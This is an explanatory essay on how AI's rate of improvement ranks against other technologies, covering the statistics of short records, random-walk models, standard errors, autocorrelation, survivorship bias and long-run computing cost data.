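# Ranking AI's Rate of Improvement Against Other Technologies: Short Records, Survivorship Bias and the Uncertainty of the Rank

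## How technologies are given improvement rates and ranked

Many technologies get cheaper or more capable by a roughly constant percentage each year. The best-known example is Moore's law, the prediction by Gordon Moore of Intel that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. Researchers have since collected measurements for dozens of other technologies, from polyethylene to magnetic resonance imaging, and calculated a yearly rate of improvement for each, so the technologies can be ranked by how fast they improve.

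Writers on artificial intelligence often rank it at or near the top of technologies by rate of improvement. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), for instance, describes AI's growth as "far exceeding the pace of traditional technological advancement", and supports this by plotting doubling times for several AI measures beside that of Moore's law. But ranking AI requires rates for many technologies, not just Moore's law. How reliable the rank is then depends on how well researchers know each rate and on which technologies they include.

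### The improvement rate

A technology's improvement rate is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of its cost or performance, signed so that improvement is positive. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, write it as the constant k in the equation

q = q₀ exp(k(t − t₀)),

where q is performance at time t and q₀ is performance at a reference time t₀. On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis the curve becomes a straight line, and k is its slope.

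An improvement rate can be converted into yearly growth or a doubling time, as with Moore's law. If the transistor count doubles in two years, its natural logarithm rises by ln 2, or 0.693, so the improvement rate is 0.35 a year. Raising e to that power gives the yearly multiple, 1.41, which is growth of 41% a year. Dividing 0.693 by the rate gives the doubling time. Costs need care because when a cost falls by 50%, the performance a dollar buys rises by 100%.

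| Improvement rate | Yearly multiple | Rise in performance | Equivalent fall in cost | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.11 | 11% | 10% | 6.9 years |
| 0.35 | 1.41 | 41% | 29% | 2 years |
| 0.69 | 2.00 | 100% | 50% | 1 year |
| 1.04 | 2.83 | 183% | 65% | 8 months |

The last row matches an estimate for AI's algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computation a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives this estimate both as a doubling time of 8 months and as an improvement of 2.83 times a year.

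Percentages in this literature are easy to misread because some are logarithmic rates and others are annual growth. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, report rates of 3 to 65% a year across the technologies studied up to then, but their rate is the slope of the logarithm. A technology improving at their 65%, or 0.65, therefore nearly doubles every year. The difference hardly matters for slow technologies (a logarithmic rate of 0.03 is growth of 3.0%), but it matters a lot for fast ones. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* puts the growth of AI capabilities, which double about every seven months, at over 200% a year. That is more than three times 65%, but in logarithmic units the two rates are 1.19 and 0.65, a ratio of less than two.

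### Cost records and performance records

A technology's improvement rate is calculated from its record of measurements, which can be one of two kinds. A cost record gives the cost per unit in dollars for each year. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives the example of solar modules, which cost about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. The cost fell by a factor of about 2,330. Dividing the natural logarithm of that factor, 7.75, by 57 years gives an average rate of 0.14 a year.

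A performance record tracks what a technology can do. In *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, Koh and Magee (2008) measure performance by dividing the desired output by what engineers must give up to get it, such as watt-hours of stored energy per kilogram of battery or calculations per second per dollar. When the denominator is money, a performance record is the inverse of a cost record. Dollars per watt and watts per dollar change at the same logarithmic rate with opposite signs, so both kinds of record can go in the same list.

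A technology's improvement rate can depend on whether the measure includes cost. Koh and Magee found that the power a transmission line carries, multiplied by the distance, improved by 13.2% a year from 1889 to 2005. Per dollar of construction cost, the same measure improved by only 4.3% a year. They admit that their cost estimates for power lines are uncertain, but it is fairly safe to conclude that a technology's improvement rate depends on how it is measured.

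Researchers compare rates of improvement rather than levels because the levels of different technologies are often measured in unrelated units. Nobody can say, for example, whether a given price per kilowatt-hour is better or worse than a given price per transistor. The yearly change in a measurement's logarithm does not depend on the unit. Switching from kilograms to pounds adds the same constant to the logarithm of every measurement in a record, and the constant cancels when one year's value is subtracted from the next. The result is a pure number per year, which a researcher can compare between chips and chemicals.

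A technology's improvement rate doesn't measure how good the technology is. Koh and Magee estimated that the energy capacitors store per kilogram grew by 14.8% a year, against 2.8% for batteries, but capacitors still stored only roughly a hundredth as much per kilogram as the best batteries.

The unit also has to keep its meaning over time. Farmer and Lafond treat the kilowatt-hour as a favourable case and the television set as a bad one, since a set bought decades later is a much better product and its price alone understates the improvement. The rate can also depend on which quantity is measured. If engineers halve the width of a transistor, four times as many fit on the same area, so the count improves at twice the rate of the width. Both measures fairly describe the same advance, but they would give it different ranks.

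### The main comparison sets

A comparison set is the group of technologies against which someone ranks AI. Three are in common use.

Farmer and Lafond's set holds 66 cost series, mostly from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database. They class 43 as chemicals, and the rest cover energy, computer hardware, consumer goods, food and genomics. Each improvement rate is the average yearly fall in the logarithm of cost. The rates run from 0.84 for DNA sequencing down to −0.13 for nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Farmer and Lafond excluded 13 series from their later analysis because they could not show a statistically significant improvement in them. Many of the records are about as short as AI's. The median has 16 yearly observations, although a few are long, such as the one for American milk, which has 79.

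The second set measures performance. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, analysed 28 technological domains, each a group of products that serve one function using one body of knowledge. Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, added magnetic materials and hybrid corn and published 398 measurements for the 30 domains. They calculated the rate as the slope of a straight line through the logarithms of the record-breaking values, using only the points after 1976 where a series was long enough. The rates run from 0.012 for hybrid corn to 0.651 for optical telecommunication. Some domains have very few data points, with only five each for 3D printing and fuel cells.

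The largest set of estimates comes from *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020), which sorts the whole US patent system into 1,757 domains and estimates a rate for each. These rates are predictions from patterns of patent citation, and no one measured the performance of most of the technologies. According to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, the estimates run from 2% a year, for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to 216%, for a class of systems that exchange information over multiple channels. More than 80% of the domains have estimated rates below 25% a year. Since the prediction method was trained on Triulzi and Magee's logarithmic rates, 216% most likely means a logarithmic rate of 2.16, or a nearly ninefold improvement every year.

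### Reading a rank off a sorted list

To find a technology's rank, sort the set from fastest to slowest, count the technologies with a higher rate, and add one. These are the fastest entries in the two measured sets:

| Rank | Cost series (Farmer and Lafond) | Rate | Performance domains (Triulzi and Magee) | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DNA sequencing | 0.84 | Optical telecommunication | 0.65 |
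| 2 | Hard disk drives | 0.58 | Wireless telecommunication | 0.50 |
| 3 | Transistors | 0.50 | Magnetic resonance imaging | 0.48 |
| 4 | DRAM (computer memory) | 0.45 | Semiconductor memory | 0.43 |
| 5 | Laser diodes | 0.36 | 3D printing | 0.38 |
| 6 | Polyester fibre | 0.12 | Computed tomography | 0.37 |

The gaps between adjacent rates in the rankings are very uneven. In the cost set, a newcomer would rank sixth with a rate of either 0.15 or 0.35, because no technology lies between laser diodes and polyester fibre. In the performance set, 3D printing, computed tomography, integrated circuits and light-emitting diodes all have rates between 0.36 and 0.38, so a tiny revision to any of them could reorder the group.

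DNA sequencing shows how much a rank can depend on the record behind it. It ranks first in the cost set, where its 13 yearly observations begin in 2001. In the performance set, genome sequencing ranks eleventh, with a rate of 0.29 based on seven measurements between 1970 and 2004. Both records measure how much sequencing a dollar buys, but they mostly cover different years.

AI is also hard to rank because its rate depends on what is measured. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 a year, a rate of 0.69 to 1.79. AI would rank second in the cost set, behind DNA sequencing, at the low end of that range and first at the high end. AI hardware improves more slowly, with computation per dollar growing by a factor of 1.5 a year according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). That is a rate of 0.41, which would rank fifth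 in either set. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, a rate of 1.6 to 2.3, which is higher than every entry in both sets.

An improvement rate measures how much more developers get from a given amount of an input, so some popular AI trends do not belong on these lists. For example, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, as updated in November 2026, shows the computation used to train frontier language models growing fivefold a year, which is growth in the amount of an input used.

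### Missing technologies and uncertain rates

Even if AI had one agreed rate and the list were sorted correctly, AI's rank could still mislead, because some technologies are missing from the list and the listed rates contain errors.

Survivorship bias is the distortion that arises when a dataset holds only cases that lasted or succeeded long enough for someone to record them. Suppose twenty laboratories each start work on a new type of battery. Five of the types improve at a rate of about 0.30, go on sale and leave ten years of price records. The other fifteen improve at 0.05, lose their funding after two years and leave no records. A researcher who later collects battery records will find five technologies with an average rate of 0.30, although the average for all twenty was 0.11. A newcomer with a rate of 0.20 would rank last of six among the recorded types, but sixth of twenty-one on the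 full list. Its position counted from the top is the same on both lists, and would change only if some of the missing batteries were faster than it. If one of the abandoned types had been improving at 0.50, the newcomer would rank seventh.

The measured rates would contain error even if the list of technologies were complete. Each rate is an estimate, because yearly improvement varies around the underlying trend. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval. A 95% interval is a range produced by a method that captures the true value 95 times in 100. The interval is wider when the yearly changes vary more or when there are fewer of them.

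In an invented example, a technology has five yearly logarithmic changes of 0.9, 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3, which average 0.5. If the shocks in different years are independent and follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for its rate runs from 0.11 to 0.89. Its four rivals have exactly known rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The estimate of 0.5 ranks it third of five, but its rank interval, the range of places consistent with the 95% interval, runs from first to last.

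Real intervals can be much narrower. Using data from 1890 to 2004, Koh and Magee report that calculations per second improved by 36.8% a year, plus or minus 2.7 points. But for the energy that capacitors store per dollar, they report 18.3% a year, plus or minus 10.0 points, so the true rate could plausibly be 9% or 28%.

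## Why a short record leaves a rate uncertain

Yearly fluctuations in a technology's progress make its rate of improvement harder to estimate. How much harder depends on whether the fluctuations fade or last, and statisticians have a standard model for each case.

### Two models of a noisy exponential

Let yₜ be the natural logarithm of a technology's performance in year t, or minus the logarithm of its cost, so that a rising y always means improvement. In the first model the technology has a fixed trend line, and each year's value misses the line by an independent error eₜ:

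yₜ = y₀ + μt + eₜ

Here μ is the improvement rate, and errors do not carry over from one year to the next. If a shortage makes a chemical expensive this year, the best guess for next year's price is still the value on the trend line.

The second model is a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

The technology starts each year from wherever it stood the year before, improves by the drift μ, and receives a random shock nₜ. The standard deviation of the shocks is the volatility, K. Applying the equation year after year gives

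yₜ = y₀ + μt + (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₜ),

which is the fixed line again, except that the sum of every shock so far has replaced the single passing error.

Suppose a technology with a true rate of 0.30 a year gets a lucky shock of 0.50 in its fifth year. If y varies around a fixed line, the effect is gone by the sixth year, and after ten years y is 3.0 above its starting value. If y follows a random walk, the effect is permanent, and y ends 3.5 above its starting value. Dividing by ten years then gives a rate of 0.35, and because the other years had shocks too, it is hard to tell that the extra 0.05 was luck.

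Either model can seem plausible for a technology. A factory that finds a cheaper process keeps it, as in the random walk, while the effect of a strike or an oil price spike eventually passes, as with a fixed line. Most earlier researchers fitted Moore's law as a fixed line. Farmer and Lafond switched to the random walk, mainly because its forecasts were more accurate on average, especially over short horizons.

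### The standard error of a drift

The natural estimate of the drift is the average yearly change. Take a record with m yearly changes, and so m + 1 yearly observations. When a researcher adds up the changes, every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. What remains is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years:

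estimated drift = (yₘ − y₀) / m

Putting the random walk into this formula gives

estimated drift = μ + (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ) / m,

so the estimate misses the true drift by the average of the shocks. The variances of independent shocks add, so their sum has a variance of mK² and a standard deviation of K√m. Dividing by m gives the standard error, the typical size of the miss:

standard error = K / √m

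Halving it takes a record four times as long.

The same estimate would be much more accurate if the series followed a fixed trend line. Its error would be only the difference between the last temporary deviation from the line and the first, divided by m, so doubling the length of the record would halve the standard error. Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, simulated both kinds of series over 100 periods, with growth of 2.5% a period and shocks of 5%. When they fitted each series with the correct model, the estimated growth rates scattered by 0.017 percentage points for the fixed line and by 0.47 points, 27 times as much, for the random walk, in which shocks last.

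The standard errors of the fastest technologies in the cost set follow from the rates and volatilities that Farmer and Lafond list. The intervals below assume independent, bell-shaped shocks and allow for K also being an estimate. Polyester fibre is included as an example of a slower technology.

| Technology | Rate | K | Yearly changes | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 12 | 0.24 | 0.31 to 1.37 |
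| Hard disk drives | 0.58 | 0.32 | 19 | 0.07 | 0.43 to 0.73 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 37 | 0.04 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
| DRAM | 0.45 | 0.38 | 36 | 0.06 | 0.32 to 0.58 |
| Laser diodes | 0.36 | 0.29 | 12 | 0.08 | 0.18 to 0.54 |
| Polyester fibre | 0.12 | 0.10 | 12 | 0.03 | 0.06 to 0.18 |

The transistor record covers 38 years, which gives 37 year-to-year changes and a standard error of 0.24/√37, or about 0.04. The DNA sequencing record covers only 13 years, which gives 12 changes and a standard error of 0.83/√12, or about 0.24. The amount of sequencing a dollar buys may therefore have had an underlying growth rate anywhere from 1.4-fold to 3.9-fold a year. That interval includes the estimated rates of the next four technologies on the list, so DNA sequencing's first place is far from certain.

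The standard error for DNA sequencing is six times that for transistors, more because of its higher volatility than its shorter record. The higher volatility raises the standard error by a factor of 3.5, while having a third as many yearly changes raises it by a factor of 1.8. If DNA sequencing stayed as volatile as it has been, it would need a record of about 440 years for its rate to be known as precisely as the transistor's. Polyester fibre has the same number of yearly changes as DNA sequencing, but its standard error is an eighth as large.

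### More data points in the same years

Measuring more often doesn't make up for a short record if the technology's progress follows a random walk. The values between the first and the last cancel out of the estimated rate, however many there are.

*On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market* (Merton, 1980) shows that using more frequent share prices doesn't make an estimate of the average return more precise. If a period of h years is split into n equal intervals, and yearly returns have a variance of σ², the return in each interval has a variance of σ²h/n. The n returns together have a variance of σ²h, so the yearly average, which is their total divided by h, has a variance of σ²/h, however many intervals there are. Merton's American data ran for 52 years, from 1926 to 1978, and yearly returns had a standard deviation of 20.4%. The standard error of the average return is therefore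 20.4/√52, or 2.8 percentage points, whether the analyst uses yearly or daily prices. That is large compared with the average return on shares above that on Treasury bills, which was about 8% a year.

More frequent measurement does improve estimates of volatility. Merton showed that the precision of a variance estimate depends on the number of observations, so its standard error is about 19 times as large with yearly data as with daily data. An analyst with a few years of daily prices can therefore know quite well how much a share fluctuates but have little idea of its average return.

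For DNA sequencing, Farmer and Lafond used one month's cost from each year. Using every available month would have given them a better estimate of K, but the standard error of the rate would still be about 0.24. Similarly, a dataset of a thousand AI models released over ten years contains only ten years of shocks.

Extra data points do reduce measurement noise, meaning errors in the recorded values, such as an unrepresentative price or a badly run test. Suppose a ten-year record has K = 0.50 and each measured logarithm is off by about 0.20. The lasting shocks alone give the drift a standard error of 0.158. Measurement errors at the two ends contribute √2 × 0.20/10, or 0.028, which brings the combined standard error to 0.161. Averaging four independent measurements at each end halves the measurement part but lowers the total only to 0.159.

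The remaining remedy is a longer record, but the rate may have changed over that time. Merton recommended using the longest history available, but doubted that the quantities he was estimating had stayed constant for so long. Short histories were no safer, since cutting three mostly good years from a sixteen-year record lowered one of his estimates of the reward investors earn for bearing risk by 76%.

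### Error bars from ordinary regression

Many researchers calculate an improvement rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithms, as Triulzi and Magee did for their 30 domains. Statistical software also reports a standard error for the slope, and the usual formula for it is correct for a fixed trend line, where each point misses the line independently of the others. In a random walk, neighbouring points share nearly all their shocks, because the value in year ten contains every shock that went into the value in year nine, plus one more. The points therefore stay above or below the fitted line for years at a time, and the formula wrongly counts each of them as independent evidence.

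Clements and Hendry worked out that the printed standard error for a random walk is too small by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of observations. In their simulation with 100 periods, the printed standard error averaged 0.043 percentage points, but the slopes scattered by 0.515 points, twelve times as much. The median record in the cost set has 16 observations, so the factor is roughly 4, and a printed standard error of 0.02 should be closer to 0.08.

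The fitted slope is almost as good an estimate of the rate as the average yearly change, which scattered by 0.47 points in the same simulation. So a list of rates from fitted lines can be usable even when their error bars are much too narrow.

A close fit is weak evidence that the error bars are right. R², the usual measure of fit, is the share of the variation in the data that the line accounts for. According to *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, fitting a line to a random walk with no drift gives an R² of around 0.44, however long the series. Conventional tests for a trend are also strongly biased towards finding one where none exists.

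Assuming a random walk when the data follow a fixed line makes the rate look more uncertain than it is. In simulations by Clements and Hendry, this mistake gave the average yearly change a standard error of 0.708 points, when its real scatter was 0.072. Picking the wrong model can therefore misstate the uncertainty by a factor of about ten in either direction, at least with 100 observations.

The statistical tests for choosing between the models are weak. Phillips and Durlauf (1988), in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, showed that two standard tests, the F test and the Hausman test, separate trends from random walks poorly. They had more success with the Durbin-Watson statistic, which is close to 2 when neighbouring errors are unrelated and close to 0 when they are very similar.

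Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, calculated that statistic for 51 products, nearly all of them from Farmer and Lafond's set. It was lower than R² for about half of the products, which is a common warning sign that a regression models lasting shocks as temporary. They fitted cost against cumulative production instead of time, but production of most of the products grew so steadily that the two are hard to tell apart. Their other checks also mostly pointed to lasting shocks. They describe these checks as informal because such tests are unreliable on short series.

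An analyst can also avoid assuming that shocks fade or that they last. *Estimating Deterministic Trends in the Presence of Serially Correlated Errors* (Canjels and Watson, 1997) builds confidence intervals for the slope that allow for not knowing whether shocks fade slowly or last forever. The paper uses the method to estimate growth in income per person in 128 countries. The method would also suit technology records, since both kinds of shock probably affect a technology's cost.

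### When one year's shock resembles the last

The formula K/√m also requires each year's shock to be independent of the one before. Real records often break this condition, partly because of how people compile them. Many figures in the cost set are yearly averages. If a price falls sharply in July, that year's average shows only half the fall and the next year's shows the rest, so one shock looks like two smaller ones in a row.

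Farmer and Lafond allow for this autocorrelation by letting part of each shock arrive a year late:

yearly change = μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

Here vₜ is the new shock, with variance σ², and θ is the part that carries over. The variance of the yearly changes, K², is then (1 + θ²)σ². But over a whole record nearly every shock counts 1 + θ times, once in its own year and θ times in the next, so the average of m changes has a variance of about (1 + θ)²σ²/m. Compared with K²/m, the variance is larger by the factor

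(1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²).

Farmer and Lafond settled on θ = 0.63, which implies a correlation of 0.45 between one year's change and the next. This correlation multiplies the variance of the estimated rate by 1.90 and its standard error by 1.38, so a record of 19 changes gives about as much information as 10 independent ones. The standard error rises from 0.04 to 0.05 for transistors and from 0.24 to 0.33 for DNA sequencing, whose 95% interval widens to roughly 0.1 to 1.6.

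The value 0.63 is much less certain than its two decimals suggest. Farmer and Lafond chose it to make the model's forecast errors as large as the errors they observed. When they instead estimated θ separately for each of the 53 improving technologies, the results varied widely. Eight were at or near the limits of −1 and 1, which usually means the estimation failed. Of the other 45, 35 were positive, and a weighted average was 0.25. With θ at 0.25, the standard error grows by a factor of only 1.21.

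If something else also made the forecasts worse, such as improvement rates that change over time, matching the errors would raise θ to compensate. Lafond and colleagues found some evidence of this when they tried the matching method on their own model. They got values of around 0.4, but these varied with the length of the record and the forecasting horizon. They took this as a sign that the model was slightly wrong or that its parameters were changing, and used a plain average of 0.19 instead. It seems reasonable to treat 1.38 as an allowance for several sources of error, and 1.2 as the correction for autocorrelation alone.

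### Faster technologies are more volatile

In the cost set, the technologies that improve fastest also fluctuate most. Farmer and Lafond fitted a straight line to the two quantities and got

K = 0.02 + 0.76 × improvement rate,

with an R² of 0.87. A technology improving at 0.10 a year would have a volatility of about 0.10, and one improving at 0.50 would have a volatility of 0.40. With 12 yearly changes each, and ignoring autocorrelation, their standard errors would be 0.03 and 0.12. In proportion to the rate these errors are similar, at roughly a quarter. But a rank depends on differences between rates, and an error of 0.12 is larger than the gaps between hard disks, transistors, DRAM and laser diodes.

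By the same formula, if a fast technology improves at a rate of 0.50, it would take 64 years of data to reduce the standard error to a tenth of that rate.

Farmer and Lafond had no prior reason to expect the link between a technology's rate of improvement and its volatility. They suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, as investors in shares do, or that fast improvement amplifies fluctuations. Part of the link may also be arithmetic, because a single jump in a short record raises both estimates. If a technology improves by 0.20 in eleven years out of twelve and by 2.0 in the other, its estimated rate is 0.35 and its estimated volatility is 0.52. Without the jump, they would be 0.20 and zero.

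The high R² depends heavily on a few points. Only five of the 53 technologies have rates above 0.12, and DNA sequencing is far from the rest in both rate and volatility. Among those five, the line predicts volatility only roughly. It gives 0.40 for transistors, against an actual 0.24, and 0.66 for DNA sequencing, against an actual 0.83. There is also a selection effect, because slow, volatile series are the kind most likely to fail Farmer and Lafond's test for significant improvement. American corn, with a rate of 0.02 and a volatility of 0.17, was one of the 13 that failed. Even so, all five fast technologies are far more volatile than a typical chemical, so a new fast technology is unlikely to be as steady as polyethylene.

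### Testing the model on past data

A standard error calculated from a model is only as reliable as the model. Farmer and Lafond checked theirs by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from only the data available at some past date and comparing it with what happened.

For each of the 53 technologies, they estimated the drift and the volatility from a window of five yearly changes, or six years of data. They used the drift to forecast every later year in the record, then moved the window forward by a year and repeated the process until the record ran out. This gives 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 cover 20 years or less. To pool technologies as different as milk and hard disks, they divided each forecast error by the volatility estimated from the same window.

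If costs follow a random walk with independent shocks, a forecast τ years ahead from a window of m changes has an average squared error of

K²(τ + τ²/m).

The τ term comes from future shocks. The τ²/m term comes from the standard error of the drift, because an error of K/√m in the yearly rate becomes an error of τK/√m after τ years. With a window of five changes and a horizon of 20 years, the two terms are 20 and 80. Long-range forecasts are therefore a direct test of how inaccurate a rate estimated from a short record is.

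The observed errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Setting θ to 0.63 brought the predictions into line with the observed errors at nearly every horizon. Forecasts from overlapping windows tend to have similar errors, which can make an ordinary significance test misleading, so Farmer and Lafond also simulated many artificial datasets with the same record lengths, rates and volatilities as the real one. The distribution of the real errors was consistent with θ = 0.63, but hard to reconcile with 0.25 and even harder to reconcile with zero.

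These results also fit the random walk better than the fixed trend line. In the example above, Clements and Hendry's formulas give an average squared error of about 21K² if costs follow fixed trend lines, and 100K² if they follow a random walk. The real errors were about double the random walk's prediction, and so roughly ten times the fixed line's. This comparison relies on thousands of pooled forecasts because a single record of 16 observations could not show the difference.

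The pool of 6,391 forecasts is less varied than its size suggests, because the number of forecasts a record supplies grows with the square of its length. American milk, the longest record, supplies 1,270 of them, while DNA sequencing supplies 28. Farmer and Lafond found much the same pattern when they gave every technology equal weight, and again when they removed half the technologies at random. But even with equal weights, most of the technologies are slow-improving chemicals, so the test provides little evidence about fast-improving ones specifically.

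Farmer and Lafond then varied the window to test whether improvement rates are stable. If a technology's rate is constant, a longer window should always improve forecasts, but if the rate changes over time, lengthening the window should eventually make them worse. They tried windows of 4, 8, 12 and 16 yearly changes, and the errors fell each time by roughly as much as constant rates would imply. For a 20-year forecast, the formula above gives an average squared error of 120K² with 4 changes and 45K² with 16. Errors did not start to rise even with windows of up to 35 changes, though only five technologies had records long enough for the longest window.

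This is decent evidence that a typical technology in the set kept a fairly steady rate for a decade or two, or at least that any changes in the rate mattered less than the noise in a short record. It doesn't show that every technology did, and Farmer and Lafond point out that some of their series contain clear breaks where the trend changed. Beyond about a decade ahead, progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast. There are fewer forecasts that far ahead, though, and up to 11 years ahead the difference could easily be chance.

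With series this short, Farmer and Lafond could not usefully test whether shocks to an individual technology last forever or fade slowly. They also could not estimate θ for each technology, so they gave all 53 the same value, though they think the true values probably differ. They tried to find out whether the model was correctly specified and concluded that they could not tell.

A change in a technology's rate is just as hard to detect. Splitting the DNA sequencing record in half leaves six changes in each part. With a volatility of 0.83, the estimated rate for each half has a standard error of 0.34, and the difference between the two rates has a standard error of 0.48, before any correction for autocorrelation. Chance could easily explain a difference between the halves unless it exceeded about 0.9 a year, which is more than the estimated rate itself.

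## Comparing one decade with a whole record

AI's trends cover roughly a decade. If other technologies have records of fifty or a hundred years, their rates average over good and bad periods, while AI's rate comes from one period that may have been unusually good. How much this matters depends partly on how long the other records are.

### How long the records are

Most records in Farmer and Lafond's cost dataset are short, with a median of 16 yearly observations. Only eight of the 66 have more than 30, and only American milk has more than 50. Another eight have ten or fewer. A ten-year AI record would be shorter than most of these, but often not by much.

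The eight longest records cover transistors, computer memory (DRAM), solar modules, aluminium, magnesium, sugar, corn and milk. The metals and foods all improve at 0.04 a year or less, which is far too slow to affect AI's rank. Of the five fastest technologies in the set, only transistors and DRAM have long records, and the other three have 20 observations or fewer.

An old technology can have a short record. Aniline, which manufacturers have used to make dyes since the nineteenth century, has only 12 observations. Many of the chemical series stop at about the same time because they come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. The set therefore mixes the early years of some technologies with the middle or late years of others.

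A few records cover a century. Koh and Magee compiled more than a hundred years of data on technologies that store, transport and transform information or energy. The information technologies improved by 19 to 37% a year over the whole period, and the energy technologies by 3 to 13%. Computing probably has the longest record of any fast-improving technology.

### Computing since 1850

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) tracks the cost of computation from hand calculation by clerks in 1850 to personal computers in 2006. Its unit of computing power is roughly that of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80.

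No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so Nordhaus linked several. He used addition speed for the early machines, a formula that includes other features for computers up to about 1975, and benchmark programs after that. To check the links, a colleague timed a Dell computer on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By this test, it was about 470 billion times as powerful as manual calculation, compared with 410 billion on the linked index. Over a century and a half, that difference barely changes the yearly rate of improvement.

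The cost of a computation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion, an average rate of 0.19 a year, but nearly all the fall came after 1945. The last column below shows where computing would rank at each period's rate if it were added to Farmer and Lafond's 66 series.

| Period | Rate | Rank in the cost set |
|---|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | 0.006 | about 63rd |
| 1945–1955 | 0.45 | 4th or 5th |
| 1955–1965 | 0.43 | 5th |
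| 1965–1975 | 0.36 | 5th or 6th |
| 1975–1985 | 0.22 | 6th |
| 1985–1995 | 0.74 | 2nd |
| 1995–2006 | 0.61 | 2nd |
| Whole record | 0.19 | 6th |

The average of 0.19 is lower than the rate in every period after 1945 and about thirty times the rate before it. Even if Nordhaus had measured everything perfectly, one decade of computing and the whole record would have different rates. The average also depends on the starting date. Had he started in 1945, it would have been about 0.47, and computing would rank fourth. (He describes the data from before 1945 as relatively crude, but the slow progress is hard to miss, since the calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk.)

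The choice of period can decide whether AI looks faster than computing. The low estimate for AI's algorithmic efficiency, 0.69 a year, is more than three times computing's average since 1850 but slightly below computing's rate for 1985 to 1995. AI hardware is improving at 0.41 a year, more slowly than computers did on average after 1945. But the 1.04 estimate for algorithmic efficiency is higher than every rate in the table, and so are the estimates of how fast the price of a fixed benchmark score is falling.

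Comparing rates over similar periods helps only if they measure the same thing. An official American price index for personal computers fell by 29% a year between 1990 and 2004, while Nordhaus's estimate of the cost of computing power fell by 57.5% a year between 1990 and 2002. He says such gaps probably arise because official indexes track the prices of components, and because a growing share of a computer's price is for things other than computation.

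Other information technologies also sped up over the long run. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, reanalysed six of Koh and Magee's series, five of which begin in the nineteenth century. Koh and Magee had fitted a constant rate to each. Nagy and colleagues fitted a curve whose rate can change:

ln y = (1/λ) ln(1 + λ(α + βt))

As λ approaches zero, this becomes an ordinary exponential with rate β. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount each year. Nagy and colleagues found a negative λ in all six series and could reject a constant rate in each.

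Their curve can't describe progress forever, because the doubling time would eventually reach zero and performance would become infinite. Two exponentials joined at a single break fitted the data about as well, so it isn't clear whether progress sped up gradually or in one jump. Nordhaus sees a jump in computing around 1944, when electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones. Nagy and colleagues don't interpret the breaks in their own data as technological revolutions, and they warn that an analyst who chooses segments after seeing the data can support almost any account of progress. This also applies to the table above, since different boundaries would give different rates.

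Farmer and Lafond suggest that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only over spans of about 50 years or less. A longer record reduces the effect of chance, but past some point it may average together periods that have little in common.

### The best decade

It is fairer to compare AI's latest decade with single decades of other technologies. The choice of decades depends on why people are interested in AI's. If it is because AI improved quickly in that decade, they should compare it with the fastest decade in each of the other records. That is probably the safer choice, because AI research dates back to the 1950s and rankings rarely include its earlier decades.

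Even a technology with a perfectly constant underlying rate will have a best decade. With ten yearly changes, a decade's measured rate has a standard error of K/√10, by the formula in the previous section. Some decades have lucky shocks and others unlucky ones. If the shocks are independent and follow a bell curve, the fastest decade exceeds the true rate by the following amounts on average:

| Number of decades | Average excess of the fastest, in standard errors |
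|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

Transistors have a rate of 0.50 and a volatility of 0.24, so the standard error for one decade is 0.076. Their record contains three full decades, and the fastest of these should have a rate of about 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.076, or 0.56. If the record covered ten decades at the same underlying rate, the fastest would be about 0.62. Multiplying the standard error by 1.38, the larger allowance for autocorrelation, raises these figures to 0.59 and 0.66.

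DRAM is more volatile, so its fastest decade out of three should be about 0.10 above its overall rate of 0.45. Corrections of this size could reorder transistors, DRAM and hard disks but are much too small to close the gap with an AI rate of 1.04. DNA sequencing, the fastest technology in the cost set, needs no correction because its record is just over a decade long.

The best decade can be even further above the average if the true rate also changes. Computing's fastest postwar decade was 0.27 above the postwar average, but a rough calculation suggests that luck could account for most of this gap. For a technology improving at 0.47 a year, Farmer and Lafond's line relating volatility to improvement predicts a volatility of 0.38. The standard error for a decade would then be 0.12, or 0.16 after the same allowance for autocorrelation. If the true rate were constant, the fastest of six decades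 would exceed the mean by 1.27 standard errors on average. With the larger standard error, that puts the fastest decade at 0.68, not far below the 0.74 that Nordhaus found.

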